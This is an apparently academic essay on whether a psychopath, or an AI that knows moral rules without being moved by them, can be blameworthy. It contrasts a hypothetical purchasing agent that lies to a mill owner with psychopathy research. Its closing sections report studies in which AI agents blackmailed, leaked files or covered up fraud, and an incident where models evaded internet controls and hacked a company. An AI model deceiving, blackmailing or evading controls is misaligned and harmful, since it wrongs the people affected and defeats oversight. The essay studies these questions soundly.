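# Knowing Right from Wrong without Caring: Psychopathy and the Culpability of Misaligned AI

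## The psychopath, the indifferent AI and the conditions for blame

Psychopathy is a clinical construct for people who show little empathy or remorse. Many of them can still correctly say which acts are wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether they deserve blame for the harm they do. An AI system might similarly represent human moral rules accurately without those rules affecting what it does, which raises the question of whether it could be culpable. To be culpable, or blameworthy, is to be a fitting target of blame for what one did. Causing something bad is not enough. When people blame a storm for a late ferry, they mean only that the storm caused the delay.

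A hypothetical case helps compare the psychopath with the indifferent AI. A hotel chain buys its bed linen through an AI agent, a program that can write to suppliers, bargain and place orders without a person approving each step. The chain tells the agent to seek low prices and forbids it to deceive. The agent falsely tells the owner of a small mill that a competitor has offered the same sheets for 8 per cent less. The owner has already explained that the mill barely breaks even, but she matches the price because she cannot afford to lose the order. When an auditor later asks the agent whether a buyer may invent a rival offer, it correctly answers that this would be wrong, because the owner relies on what the buyer tells her to decide what she can afford, and the lie stops her from making that decision for herself. The agent already had this knowledge when it wrote to her, but it lied to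 get a lower price.

Suppose a linen salesman is a psychopath. He knows that a guesthouse owner is short of money, yet he falsely tells her that another customer will pay more for his last stock, and she pays more to get it. He lies to raise his commission. Like the agent, he can explain what is wrong with such a lie, in much the same words.

The case assumes that the purchasing agent accurately represents the norm against lying and that the norm does not motivate it. Both assumptions would be hard to establish about a real system. Any system of which both are true is an indifferent AI. The purchasing agent is also a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend and would reject. A system can have one of these features without the other. An indifferent AI might behave impeccably for as long as honesty served its goals, and a misaligned AI might be mistaken about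 the moral rules rather than indifferent to them.

### Patients and the philosophers' psychopath

Hervey Cleckley's *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) did much to shape the modern picture of the psychopath. The title refers to how normal his patients seemed. *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy* (Brink, 2013) points out that they included people with no criminal record as well as offenders, and that they were not usually delusional or incoherent.

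Clinicians and researchers now mostly assess psychopathy with Robert Hare's 20-item Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R). The assessor reads the person's file, conducts a semi-structured interview and scores each item as absent, partly present or definitely present. Most items fall under two factors. The emotional-interpersonal factor covers superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation, shallow feeling, callousness, lack of remorse and a refusal to accept responsibility. The antisocial factor includes impulsiveness, irresponsibility, juvenile delinquency, poor control of behaviour and a lack of realistic long-term goals. The PCL-R measures psychopathy by degree, with a conventional threshold for diagnosis. Sinnott-Armstrong writes in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that psychopaths make up less than one per cent of the general population but a disproportionately large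 share of prisoners.

A checklist score is a rather indirect guide to what philosophers want to know, which is whether a person can see somebody else's suffering as a reason to hold back. People can reach the threshold with different mixtures of traits, and no item tests for this ability. The item on callousness comes closest, but a person might feel nothing for others and still understand that other people's pain is a reason not to hurt them.

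Philosophers have therefore mostly argued about a simplified, idealised psychopath. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, adopts the philosopher Dana Nelkin's description of psychopaths as generally rational agents who are "constitutionally incapable of seeing other people's pain as a reason" not to hurt them. This idealised psychopath plans, weighs considerations and acts on the result, so he is more rational than many patients, whose impulsiveness and aimlessness count towards a diagnosis on the PCL-R. He is also more thoroughly impaired, because he completely lacks the ability to see others' pain as a reason, which real patients may have to some degree.

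The arguments about blame concern the idealised figure. If they are sound, they hold for anyone who fits the description. The linen salesman can fit it exactly because he is invented, but whether any patient does is an empirical question that experiments with psychopaths can help answer. Brink thinks the empirical work is unsettled in several respects and doubts that, given what is now known, the law should recognise psychopathy as an excuse.

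The indifferent AI fits the idealised psychopath better than the patients do in one way, since the purchasing agent need not be impulsive or disorganised. But the idealised psychopath is defined as unable to see another's pain as a reason, while the indifferent AI is defined only as not motivated by moral norms, which leaves open whether it could have been. An ordinary greedy buyer who told the mill owner the same lie would also have been unmoved by her difficulties, but we would not normally conclude that he was incapable of being moved.

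### Blame, excuse and exemption

Much of the philosophical debate starts from P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which drew attention to how much people mind about the attitudes behind what others do to them. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much if it was an accident as if they did it out of contempt, but contempt causes a resentment that an accident does not. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. They include gratitude and forgiveness as well as resentment, and they rest on a demand that others show us some degree of goodwill or regard. Resentment on somebody else's behalf is indignation, and we may feel guilt when we make the same demand of ourselves. So the mill owner who discovers the lie will resent it, and her neighbours may be indignant.

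Her resentment does not show that the agent is blameworthy, since people also get angry with printers. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy (2005) argues that an agent is morally responsible for an act when the reactive attitudes towards the agent for that act are justified. Levy separates this from the question of whether anyone should punish the agent, or even voice the blame. It might be useful to treat an agent as responsible even when the agent is not.

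Strawson sorted the considerations that remove resentment into two groups. Pleas such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed" change how we see the injury but not how we see the person. We can still demand regard from him, but he did not withhold it. Philosophers now generally call these pleas excuses. The purchasing agent would have had an excuse if a fraudster had sent it a forged offer from a competitor and it had passed the figure on in good faith. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child" or an appeal to severe mental illness, change how we see the person. These are exemptions, which remove an agent, temporarily or permanently, from the group of those who can be blamed.

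Brink warns against treating the line between them as sharp. Children grow up, medication can end a psychosis, and a paralysing fear may affect some choices and spare the rest. He prefers to think of exemptions as comparatively global or standing excuses. This suits the psychopath, whose supposed incapacity is lasting but covers only one kind of reason. Brink also separates excuses from justifications with a small formula. Blame and punishment should be proportional to desert *D*, where

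*D* = *W* × *R*,

*W* is the wrong done and *R* is the agent's responsibility for it. A justification denies *W*, and an excuse denies or reduces *R*. Nothing justified either lie in the linen case, so *W* is not in doubt. If the agent or the salesman escapes blame, it must be because *R* is zero.

We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards those we exempt. We see the person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train, and though we may talk or negotiate with him, we can only pretend to reason with him. Strawson mentioned the "moral idiot" among those who are incapacitated for ordinary relationships, which suggests that he would have put the idealised psychopath there. We can also see the purchasing agent this way, and usually do, since engineers manage and train AI systems anyway. This is not enough to exempt it, because, as Strawson noticed, we can take the same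 attitude towards perfectly normal adults, as a matter of policy or for relief from the strains of involvement.

### What the agent must know and be able to do

The dispute is mainly about two conditions for blameworthiness. The epistemic condition concerns what an agent must know or believe about an act to be blameworthy for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes several versions. The strictest requires a conscious belief, at the moment of acting, that the act is wrong all things considered. A weaker version requires a belief that the act has the features that make it wrong, such as harming someone. The weakest requires only the capacity to become aware of the act's wrongness or of those features.

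On the face of it, the strictest candidate counts against the salesman and the purchasing agent, though one might expect it to favour them. Everyone in that debate agrees that a person who does wrong while consciously believing it to be wrong is blameworthy, provided the other conditions hold. If the salesman has the rule in mind as he lies, and really believes it, he seems to fit that description. But he may not really believe it. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that psychopaths can tell you that murder is wrong, but that the law in many places asks whether the defendant could appreciate the wrongfulness of the act, which is more than knowing that others prohibit it. The agent's fluent answer to the auditor raises a similar doubt.

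The capacity condition concerns what an agent must be able to do. Brink analyses it as normative competence, which has a cognitive part (the ability to recognise right and wrong) and a volitional part (the ability to act accordingly). When the reasons are moral, this is moral competence. Other writers similarly divide responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, which is recognising that a reason exists, and reactivity, which is acting on it. Brink adds that the agent must be free of coercion and duress, as both liars in the linen case were.

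Blame requires having these capacities, whether or not one uses them. If it required using them successfully, doing wrong would itself be an excuse, and nobody would ever be blameworthy. Brink also argues that it is not enough for the agent to respond in some extreme situation. He gives the example of an agoraphobe who would leave the house only under threat of imminent death. We should not blame her for staying in when going out would have prevented a minor theft. Brink settles on a deliberately vague standard between these two, on which the agent must *regularly* recognise sufficient reason to act and conform to it. We can therefore infer little about the purchasing agent's capacities from one lie. We would need to know what it does across a range of cases in which honesty has drawbacks.

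We would also need to know which reasons it responds to. The salesman is honest whenever he might get caught, so he responds to some reasons. Theorists disagree about whether that is enough for moral responsibility. One camp holds that the general capacity for practical reasoning, or rational self-governance, is sufficient. The other holds that this capacity is necessary, but that a responsible agent must also be able to grasp and respond to distinctly moral reasons. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* places the psychopath "as often described" exactly in this area of disagreement.

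The epistemic and capacity conditions are easy to tell apart in ordinary cases, since a driver may not know about a hazard she was able to avoid. They overlap in the psychopath's case, because if he cannot grasp moral reasons, he is both ignorant of something and unable to remedy that ignorance.

### Three senses of responsibility, three verdicts

So far "responsible" has been used in a single sense, but Gary Watson argued that it has two, attributability and accountability. In Levy's summary of Watson, an act is attributable to an agent when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. Accountability also requires that she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid breaking the standard, since otherwise it would be unfair to confront or sanction her. David Shoemaker added answerability, the sense in which we can ask an agent to justify the judgment behind an act. T. M.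 Scanlon and Angela Smith also use this idea, but they do not treat it as a separate kind of responsibility. On their view, I can be asked to defend my political opinions but not my height, because only the opinions depend on my judgment. Meyer (2016) uses the psychopath as a test case for all three senses and argues that an agent can be responsible in one sense but not another.

Attributability looks the easiest of the three for an AI to satisfy, but the origin of the AI's dispositions complicates this. An act does not express the agent if it results from hypnosis or from someone tampering with her brain, and other people produced every disposition the purchasing agent has. For human beings, Scanlon appeals to permanence. He holds that a change of character brought on by illness or injury is the agent's own if it lasts and she does not reject it, but not if it is temporary. Levy objects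 with a case in which a neuroscientist alters a man's character for the worse and may or may not reverse the operation later. Whether the man is blameworthy today would then depend on what the neuroscientist does tomorrow, which seems absurd. Such an operation on a human being is science fiction, but a developer can retrain a model or restore an earlier version at any time, so anyone who wants to attribute the lie to the purchasing agent needs an answer to Levy that does not rely on permanence.

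Talbert arranges views on whether the idealised psychopath is blameworthy along a continuum. At one end, Scanlon, Smith and Talbert himself hold that the psychopath is blameworthy in every sense, because an agent to whom we can attribute cruelty is thereby accountable for it. In the middle, Watson and Shoemaker hold that he is blameworthy in only one sense, since his cruelty is attributable to him but he is not accountable for it. At the other end, Nelkin holds that he is not blameworthy in any sense, because cruelty itself requires a moral competence he lacks. Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed Nelkin's paper for the online journal Jotwell, stresses how unusual it is to deny that the psychopath is cruel, because Watson and his critics had all taken his bad character for granted.

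These philosophers stipulate the same idealised psychopath but disagree about what moral competence is needed for. Talbert's side holds that blame does not require it. A general ability to weigh reasons is enough, and whether someone is blameworthy depends on quality of will, the regard or disregard for others that an act expresses. For Watson, blame depends on a capacity for moral reciprocity, without which it makes no sense to hold someone to moral demands. Nelkin agrees that quality of will matters, but thinks that an agent who cannot see others' interests as reasons cannot show genuine disregard for them.

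In the reconstruction Finlay (2011) gives in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, Shoemaker argues that psychopaths lack criminal responsibility because an emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay thinks that both the deficiency and the insensitivity are ambiguous, and that the argument either relies on the ambiguity or conflicts with the empirical evidence. Much of the recent debate has centred on the epistemic condition, but Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, argues that even a psychopath who understood what morality requires would not merit full blame, because the content of his actions is not of the right kind.

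In the mill owner's case, whether the purchasing agent is blameworthy depends on different facts under each view. On Talbert's view, it is blameworthy if it really judged that her loss was no reason to stop, rather than merely producing the message most likely to lower the price. Watson would also require it to be able to take part in relations of mutual demand. For Nelkin, it must have been able to treat her loss as a reason in its own right, which we cannot infer from the fact that it lied.

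## What tests show psychopaths understand about morality

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well real psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from other rule violations. Their results bear on the cognitive part of the capacity condition.

### The moral/conventional task

The most influential test comes from research on children. Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, asked schoolchildren whether it would be okay to hit another child, or to wear pyjamas to school, if there were no rule against it. Most thought hitting would still be wrong but were more relaxed about the pyjamas. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris retells Turiel's exchange with a five-year-old boy, who thought hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, because of the harm it does, but that a child could go naked on warm days if the school had no rule against it. Children generally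 draw this distinction from about the age of three.

The moral/conventional task turns Turiel's questions into a test with scores. The psychologist James Blair, who gave it to adult psychopaths in 1995, used eight short stories set in a school. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks another child over, smashes the school piano or takes another child's bag. In the four conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, used the same stories and asked four questions about each. Someone who draws the distinction would answer roughly like this:

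| Question | Hitting another child | Talking in class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it OK to do it? | No | No |
| How bad was it, from 1 to 10? | Very bad | Less bad |
| Why is it bad? | "It will hurt him" | "It's not acceptable to do that" |
| If the teacher said that anybody can do it, would it be OK? | No | Yes |

The task assumes that moral breaches are more serious than conventional ones, that people object to them because of what happens to the victim, and that no authority can make them acceptable. Arguments about psychopaths have mostly been about the last assumption, independence from authority. If a teacher permits hitting, it no longer breaks a rule but still hurts just as much, so anyone who still objects must have a reason besides the rule.

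### Blair's odd result

Blair compared a small group of psychopaths, who scored high on Hare's checklist, with non-psychopathic controls. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the psychopaths as psychiatric hospital patients in the legal category of "Psychopathic Disorder".

*On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths* (Godman and Jefferson, 2017) reports that Blair's psychopaths and controls differed in how serious they thought the moral and conventional breaches were. The psychopaths were also far less likely to mention harm to another person when they explained why a moral breach was wrong. They tended to say that even talking in class was still wrong when the teacher allowed it, so they treated the conventional rules much as the controls treated the moral ones. One might instead expect a psychopath who sees morality as just another set of rules to say that hitting is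 fine once the teacher allows it.

Blair thought the imprisoned psychopaths insisted on respect for every rule because seeming reformed might get them out sooner. In his view, they saw no difference between a rule against hitting and a rule against talking, because they lacked the empathy that makes other people's suffering a reason in itself. Levy and others built on this reading to argue that psychopaths do not understand moral demands as moral, and so are not to blame for violating them. But the philosophers Manuel Vargas, Shaun Nichols and Ishtiyaque Haji have suggested that the same answers might instead show that psychopaths see all norms as moral.

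These readings have different consequences for blame. Someone who privately regards the rule against hitting as a mere school regulation may lack something that blameworthiness requires, whereas someone who thinks talking in class is wrong whatever the teacher says seems, if anything, to have too much morality. The scarcity of references to victims fits Blair's reading better, because a person who moralised everything would probably mention victims more often. But it does not rule out the other reading, because such a person might think morality consists entirely of commands, as some religious views hold.

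In Blair's later work, children with psychopathic tendencies judged breaches much as other children did while the rules were in force, but they distinguished less between moral and conventional breaches once the teacher gave permission. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) point out that adult psychopaths tend to call most of the acts forbidden, while young ones tend to call most of them permissible. It is hard to see why the same emotional deficit would have opposite effects at different ages. Cima and colleagues also object that the adults were judging stories written for children.

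### Attempts to repeat it

Dolan and Fullam gave the task to 115 male offenders aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offender institutions in north-west England. All had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent antisocial behaviour in young people. The researchers grouped them by high, medium and low scores on a youth version of Hare's checklist. Under the normal rules, the high scorers distinguished moral from conventional breaches as well as the others did, but they judged both kinds more leniently than the low scorers did.

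When the teacher gave permission, the high scorers drew less of a distinction than the medium scorers. This partly agrees with Blair, but Dolan and Fullam report a difference from the medium scorers, not the low scorers. If psychopathy itself weakened the distinction, the gap should have been widest between the high and low scorers.

Dolan and Fullam also withheld the boys' answers from custodial staff. If the boys believed this, they had little to gain by seeming strict, and they erred on the lenient side. This somewhat supports Blair's suspicion that his adult patients were answering to make a good impression.

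In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to make a good impression. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison, that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong whether or not any rule forbade them. Participants had to decide which half, so they could not call every act wrong. Under these conditions, a prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. The researchers conclude that there is not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

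Levy reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in the prisoners' responses. This may mean that many of them treated the task as a puzzle about how people classify things, although intelligence presumably also helps people understand morality. Prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as shallow feeling and callousness, did somewhat worse, as one would expect if Blair is right that empathy helps people draw the distinction. But prisoners with more antisocial traits also scored lower, and it is less obvious how a lack of empathy would explain that.

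Forcing the prisoners to choose also meant that they could score well whatever they thought of the rules. A prisoner who thinks every rule is sacred and one who thinks no rule matters would both get a perfect score if they could tell that hitting belongs with the moral breaches and talking in class does not. The study is therefore good evidence that psychopaths can sort wrongs into the usual categories, but little evidence of what they themselves would object to if the teacher gave permission. Levy argues that it tested only their predictions of what most people think.

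### Dilemmas and moral reasoning

Other researchers have given psychopaths moral dilemmas. In the best-known pair, a runaway train is about to kill five people. In one version you can save them by flipping a switch that diverts the train onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other you have to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable. If this is because they are averse to harming someone with their own hands, people with little empathy should be more willing than most to push.

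Cima and colleagues gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance than by physical contact. The groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.81), despite signs that the psychopaths were less emotional. A standard stress test raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other men but not significantly in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

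The study is too small to support that conclusion by itself. In eleven of the dilemmas, physically harming one person would benefit others. The psychopaths were more willing than the controls to cause the harm in eight of them, and in four of those eight the gap was between 20 and 40 per cent. With only 14 psychopaths, such gaps could be due to chance, but the study could also easily have missed a real difference.

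The wording of the question, "Would you…?", is also a problem, because a person might say that he would push the man while thinking it wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) separates the two and reports that high levels of these traits change what people say they would do, but not what they judge to be right or wrong.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas like these, and others used tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. A typical Kohlberg test asks whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Researchers score the kind of reason a person finds important, and count appeals to general principles as more advanced than appeals to self-interest. The meta-analysis did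 not include the moral/conventional task.

Overall, psychopathy had a correlation of 0.14 with atypical moral judgment (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Psychopathy therefore explained about 2 per cent of the variance in moral judgment. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for the reasoning tests, though the latter was not statistically significant. These correlations may be too high, because the average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although that difference fell just short of significance.

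Correlations in individual samples also varied widely around the average, from −0.41 to 0.67. Marshall and colleagues estimate that about 85 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Roughly nine in ten participants were students or members of the public, and few of them would have met the threshold for a diagnosis, though the results did not differ significantly by type of sample.

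The dilemmas also may not measure a defect. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the atypical answer, but a committed utilitarian would give that answer on principle. So a higher correlation might not have shown that psychopaths understand less about morality. The low correlation still makes it hard to believe that they have a large, general deficit in moral judgment, at least about hypothetical cases.

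### How much harm matters to them

Most of these tests do not measure how much weight people give to someone else's suffering. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes closer, because it measures how much people care about harm, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity. In a second analysis of six studies, Marshall and colleagues found that people higher in psychopathy put less weight on harm (a correlation of −0.26) and on fairness (−0.17). But they also put somewhat less weight on purity and authority, and the result for harm was not significantly stronger than the others.

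Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, assessed 222 adult male offenders for clinical psychopathy and found a more selective pattern, in which higher scores went with less support for preventing harm and for fairness, but not for the other three concerns. This fits the idea that psychopaths' moral abnormality lies mainly in how they regard victims. But the finding falls well short of showing the idealised psychopath, because the prisoners with high scores may still have given harm some weight.

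Dilemmas about physical harm may be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything for the victim. In the study, members of the public answered separate questions about causing emotional distress, and psychopathic traits did affect their judgments about making others afraid. The linen case is closer to this than to a trolley problem, because the guesthouse owner has reason to fear running out of money.

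### Doubts about the moral/conventional distinction

The moral/conventional task is informative about psychopaths only if its three criteria go together in other people. David Shoemaker has argued that they often do not, and Levy, who accepts much of the criticism, gives examples. Pinching someone is wrong because it hurts, but it is less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. The rule against punching people is a moral one, yet boxers can waive it.

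Shoemaker concludes that moral rules depend on authority too, but the authority is the person who would suffer. A teacher cannot permit one child to pull another's hair, because it is not the teacher's hair. If he is right, asking about the teacher's permission tests whether someone knows who is entitled to give it. A psychopath could know this and still not care whether the child whose hair is pulled agreed.

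Even ordinary people do not always answer as the task assumes. Godman and Jefferson describe an online survey by Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) that used examples other than the school stories. In a significant number of cases, participants let an authority's permission affect their judgment even though somebody clearly got hurt. Some of the harms served a future benefit and others responded to an earlier offence, so the examples were not clean tests. Still, the survey makes it risky to treat unusual answers as a sign of moral blindness.

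Philosophers have nonetheless relied heavily on Blair's small study. Sackris found more than 1,800 citations of it, and notes that the supposed incapacity of psychopaths has been used both for and against moral rationalism, the view that we reach moral judgments mainly by reasoning. In an earlier review, from 2022, Sackris argued that there is no substantial evidence that psychopaths fail to understand the distinction between moral and conventional rules, and that we should reject Blair's study on several grounds. Given how poorly the result has replicated, Sackris seems right to reject the strong claim that psychopaths cannot draw the distinction. The smaller differences that later studies found, especially those connected with emotional traits, are harder to dismiss.

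### Testing reactions instead of answers

All these tests rely on what people say, and psychopaths have a reputation for lying. Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped run the forced-choice study of prisoners, has since proposed testing implicit moral attitudes instead. These are quick, automatic reactions that people may have regardless of what they say they believe. The idea comes from research on implicit bias, where people who sincerely endorse equality may still react negatively to members of some groups.

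He and his collaborators used sequential priming, in which a word appears briefly before something else that the participant has to respond to. If the word "murder" automatically triggers a negative reaction, that reaction should make the next response more negative. A statistical method called process dissociation then separates this automatic influence from deliberate control. The effect takes less than a second, which makes it hard to fake.

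The researchers found the expected effect in prisoners low in psychopathy. In prisoners high in psychopathy, words for moral wrongs had much less effect or none, although other unpleasant things still affected them normally. Sinnott-Armstrong infers that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them in the legal sense.

This result is harder to attribute to impression management, but inferring a lack of appreciation from a weak reaction is a large step. A homicide detective might stop reacting to the word "murder" after twenty years in the job, but we would not conclude that she no longer appreciates why murder is wrong. Perhaps she can appreciate it only because she once reacted normally, but the test does not show that. Sinnott-Armstrong also limits his claim to core prohibitions, such as those on murder and serious assault. He allows that people who are not psychopaths disagree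 or lack shared reactions in some grey areas, which may well include a salesman's bluff about another customer.

A simpler way to study the same issue is to ask people both what society accepts and what they accept themselves. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers answered both questions about a set of moral dilemmas. The results suggest that psychopathic traits are linked both to a different understanding of what society considers wrong and to different personal standards. This complicates the slogan that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care, because they may also differ in what they know.

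### What to conclude about any one psychopath

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that researchers have taken the mixed findings to reflect a puzzling combination of normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behaviour. When psychopaths have no reason to exaggerate, they mostly classify wrongs as other people do, so "normal" is close to accurate for that part of moral knowledge. The evidence that they fail to appreciate what makes those acts wrong is weaker, because it rests on small or indirect differences, such as how often they mention victims or how a word affects their next response.

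Both findings are about averages, and psychopaths differ from one another in ways that a total score doesn't show. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different facets of the PCL-R had contrasting associations with decisions in moral dilemmas, which might explain why earlier studies disagreed. Marshall and colleagues discuss an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders, in which those who were more callous and shallow appealed to advanced moral reasons more often, while those who were more impulsive or manipulative did so less often. But when prisoners had to sort moral from conventional wrongs, the callous and shallow ones did worse. Callousness may therefore affect some parts of moral understanding differently from others, though 29 people are too few to be confident of that.

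Godman and Jefferson think the evidence does not justify excusing psychopaths as a class, but they allow that some may have deficits so severe that they do not deserve blame. To find out whether an actual salesman was one of them, we would have to test more than his ability to say which acts are wrong.

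## What AI models represent about morality and what moves them

Researchers who study AI models have a similar problem, because almost any current model can explain why a buyer should not invent a rival offer. Systems like the purchasing agent usually run on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

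A study might measure the moral verdicts an AI model gives when asked, the moral information in its internal activity, or the effect of either on its behavior. An indifferent AI would give good verdicts and have the moral information, but neither would affect its behavior.

### Right answers and imitation

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 for testing whether language models have moral competence. They start from Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026). According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), moral performance means producing acceptable answers, and moral competence means being able to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. This competence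 is narrower than the moral competence philosophers discuss in connection with blame, because a model could have good reasons for its answers and still not act on them.

Haas and colleagues worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Models learn from countless statements that lying in business is wrong, so a model that condemns the lie to the mill owner may only be repeating them. We could test for this by changing the case. Suppose two colleagues on a negotiation course have agreed that either may bluff, and one of them invents a rival offer. Anyone who understands why the lie to the mill owner was wrong can see that the reason no longer applies. A model that had only learned to associate invented offers with wrongdoing would probably condemn the colleague too.

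In their roadmap, Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests as well as confirmatory ones. They also note that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, so a model may reach the right verdict because of the wrong consideration. Another difficulty is that the same model can argue from several incompatible moral standpoints without having a stable one of its own. Haas and colleagues are more concerned with safety than with blame. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors is based, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants.

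*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing tests rely too much on ready-made scenarios that already point out the morally relevant facts. Blair's school stories also make these facts obvious, because they contain little besides the hitting or the talking. Kilov and colleagues instead score five abilities: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving moral reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing. On familiar vignettes, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics, but several did worse than people at picking out the relevant facts from irrelevant detail. The purchasing agent would have to do this if the mill owner mentioned her finances in a long email about thread counts and delivery dates. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) also warns that existing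 evaluations may not assess moral reasoning adequately.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* denies that current models have moral competence in the stronger sense that requires motivation and concern for others. We cannot tell whether a model has these from its moral verdicts, even when they are well reasoned.

### Information inside the network

Researchers can look for moral information inside a network by recording its activity while it processes descriptions of acts. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful acts from harmless ones using only that activity. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activity contains information that distinguishes the two, though that information may have more to do with unpleasant words than with wrongness.

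The network may also make no use of the moral information in its activity. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand does nothing with this information. To show that moral information affects a model's conduct, researchers would have to alter the activity that carries it and see whether the conduct changed. The priming experiments on prisoners have a similar limitation, because they measured an automatic reaction to the word "murder" without showing that the reaction restrains anyone.

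### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' stated values with the actions they choose. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics (such as work, health and religion) and 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list (such as honesty, equality, creativity and wealth). For each of the 7,392 combinations, they asked a model how much it agreed with the value. Separately, they had it choose between two short descriptions of actions, one written to express the value and the other to reject it.

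For most of these models, the stated values help predict the choices. The two answers differed in 14 to 19 per cent of the combinations, depending on the model. If a model's two answers were unrelated, and each was "agree" three-quarters of the time, they would differ in more than a third of cases. Shen and colleagues call the gaps substantial, and report average "alignment rates" ranging from 0.18 for the worst model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to 0.56 for the best, GPT-4o-mini. These rates are F1 scores for the less common answer, "disagree", so they can be low even when most answers match. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

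Many of the clashes are also not moral failures. In one, a model rejected the value of social power but, in a scenario about work in India, chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. Team leaders normally do these things. In another, a model that endorsed loyalty chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, which many people would admire.

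The actions were also only descriptions, so choosing one is closer to saying that you would push the man off the footbridge than to pushing him. The study therefore mostly compares two kinds of statement, and we need other evidence about what models do when they can act.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, tested models as agents in simulated scenarios, including one where the agent could blackmail an executive and another where it could pass confidential files to a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, the company behind the research, tested 16 models from several developers. The models would normally refuse harmful requests, but they sometimes resorted to blackmail, espionage or worse when they could reach their goals only by acting unethically. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives rates of such behaviour for the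 company's own models, the highest being 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic emphasised that the tests restricted what the models could do. In ordinary use, the model might be able to object, ask for help or carry on with its work, so the 96 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often it would blackmail anyone. The result does show that the model could take a seriously harmful step in some circumstances.

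Newer models do much better on the same test. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an independent attempt to repeat the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several companies. All the models clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario they mostly refused or hedged, and many of the hedges seem to have been refusals cut off by a length limit.

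These improvements are hard to interpret because the scenarios are now public and developers can train against them. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder, less public scenarios. Anthropic's experience supports this caution. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero by training it on artificial scenarios of the same general kind, but in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

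The blackmail scenario also differs from the linen case because the agent turns against the people it works for. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests models whose goals on behalf of a company conflict with ethics or the law, and reports that some agents explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. This is closer to the linen case, where the purchasing agent wrongs an outsider to get a better result for its employer.

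### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had set.

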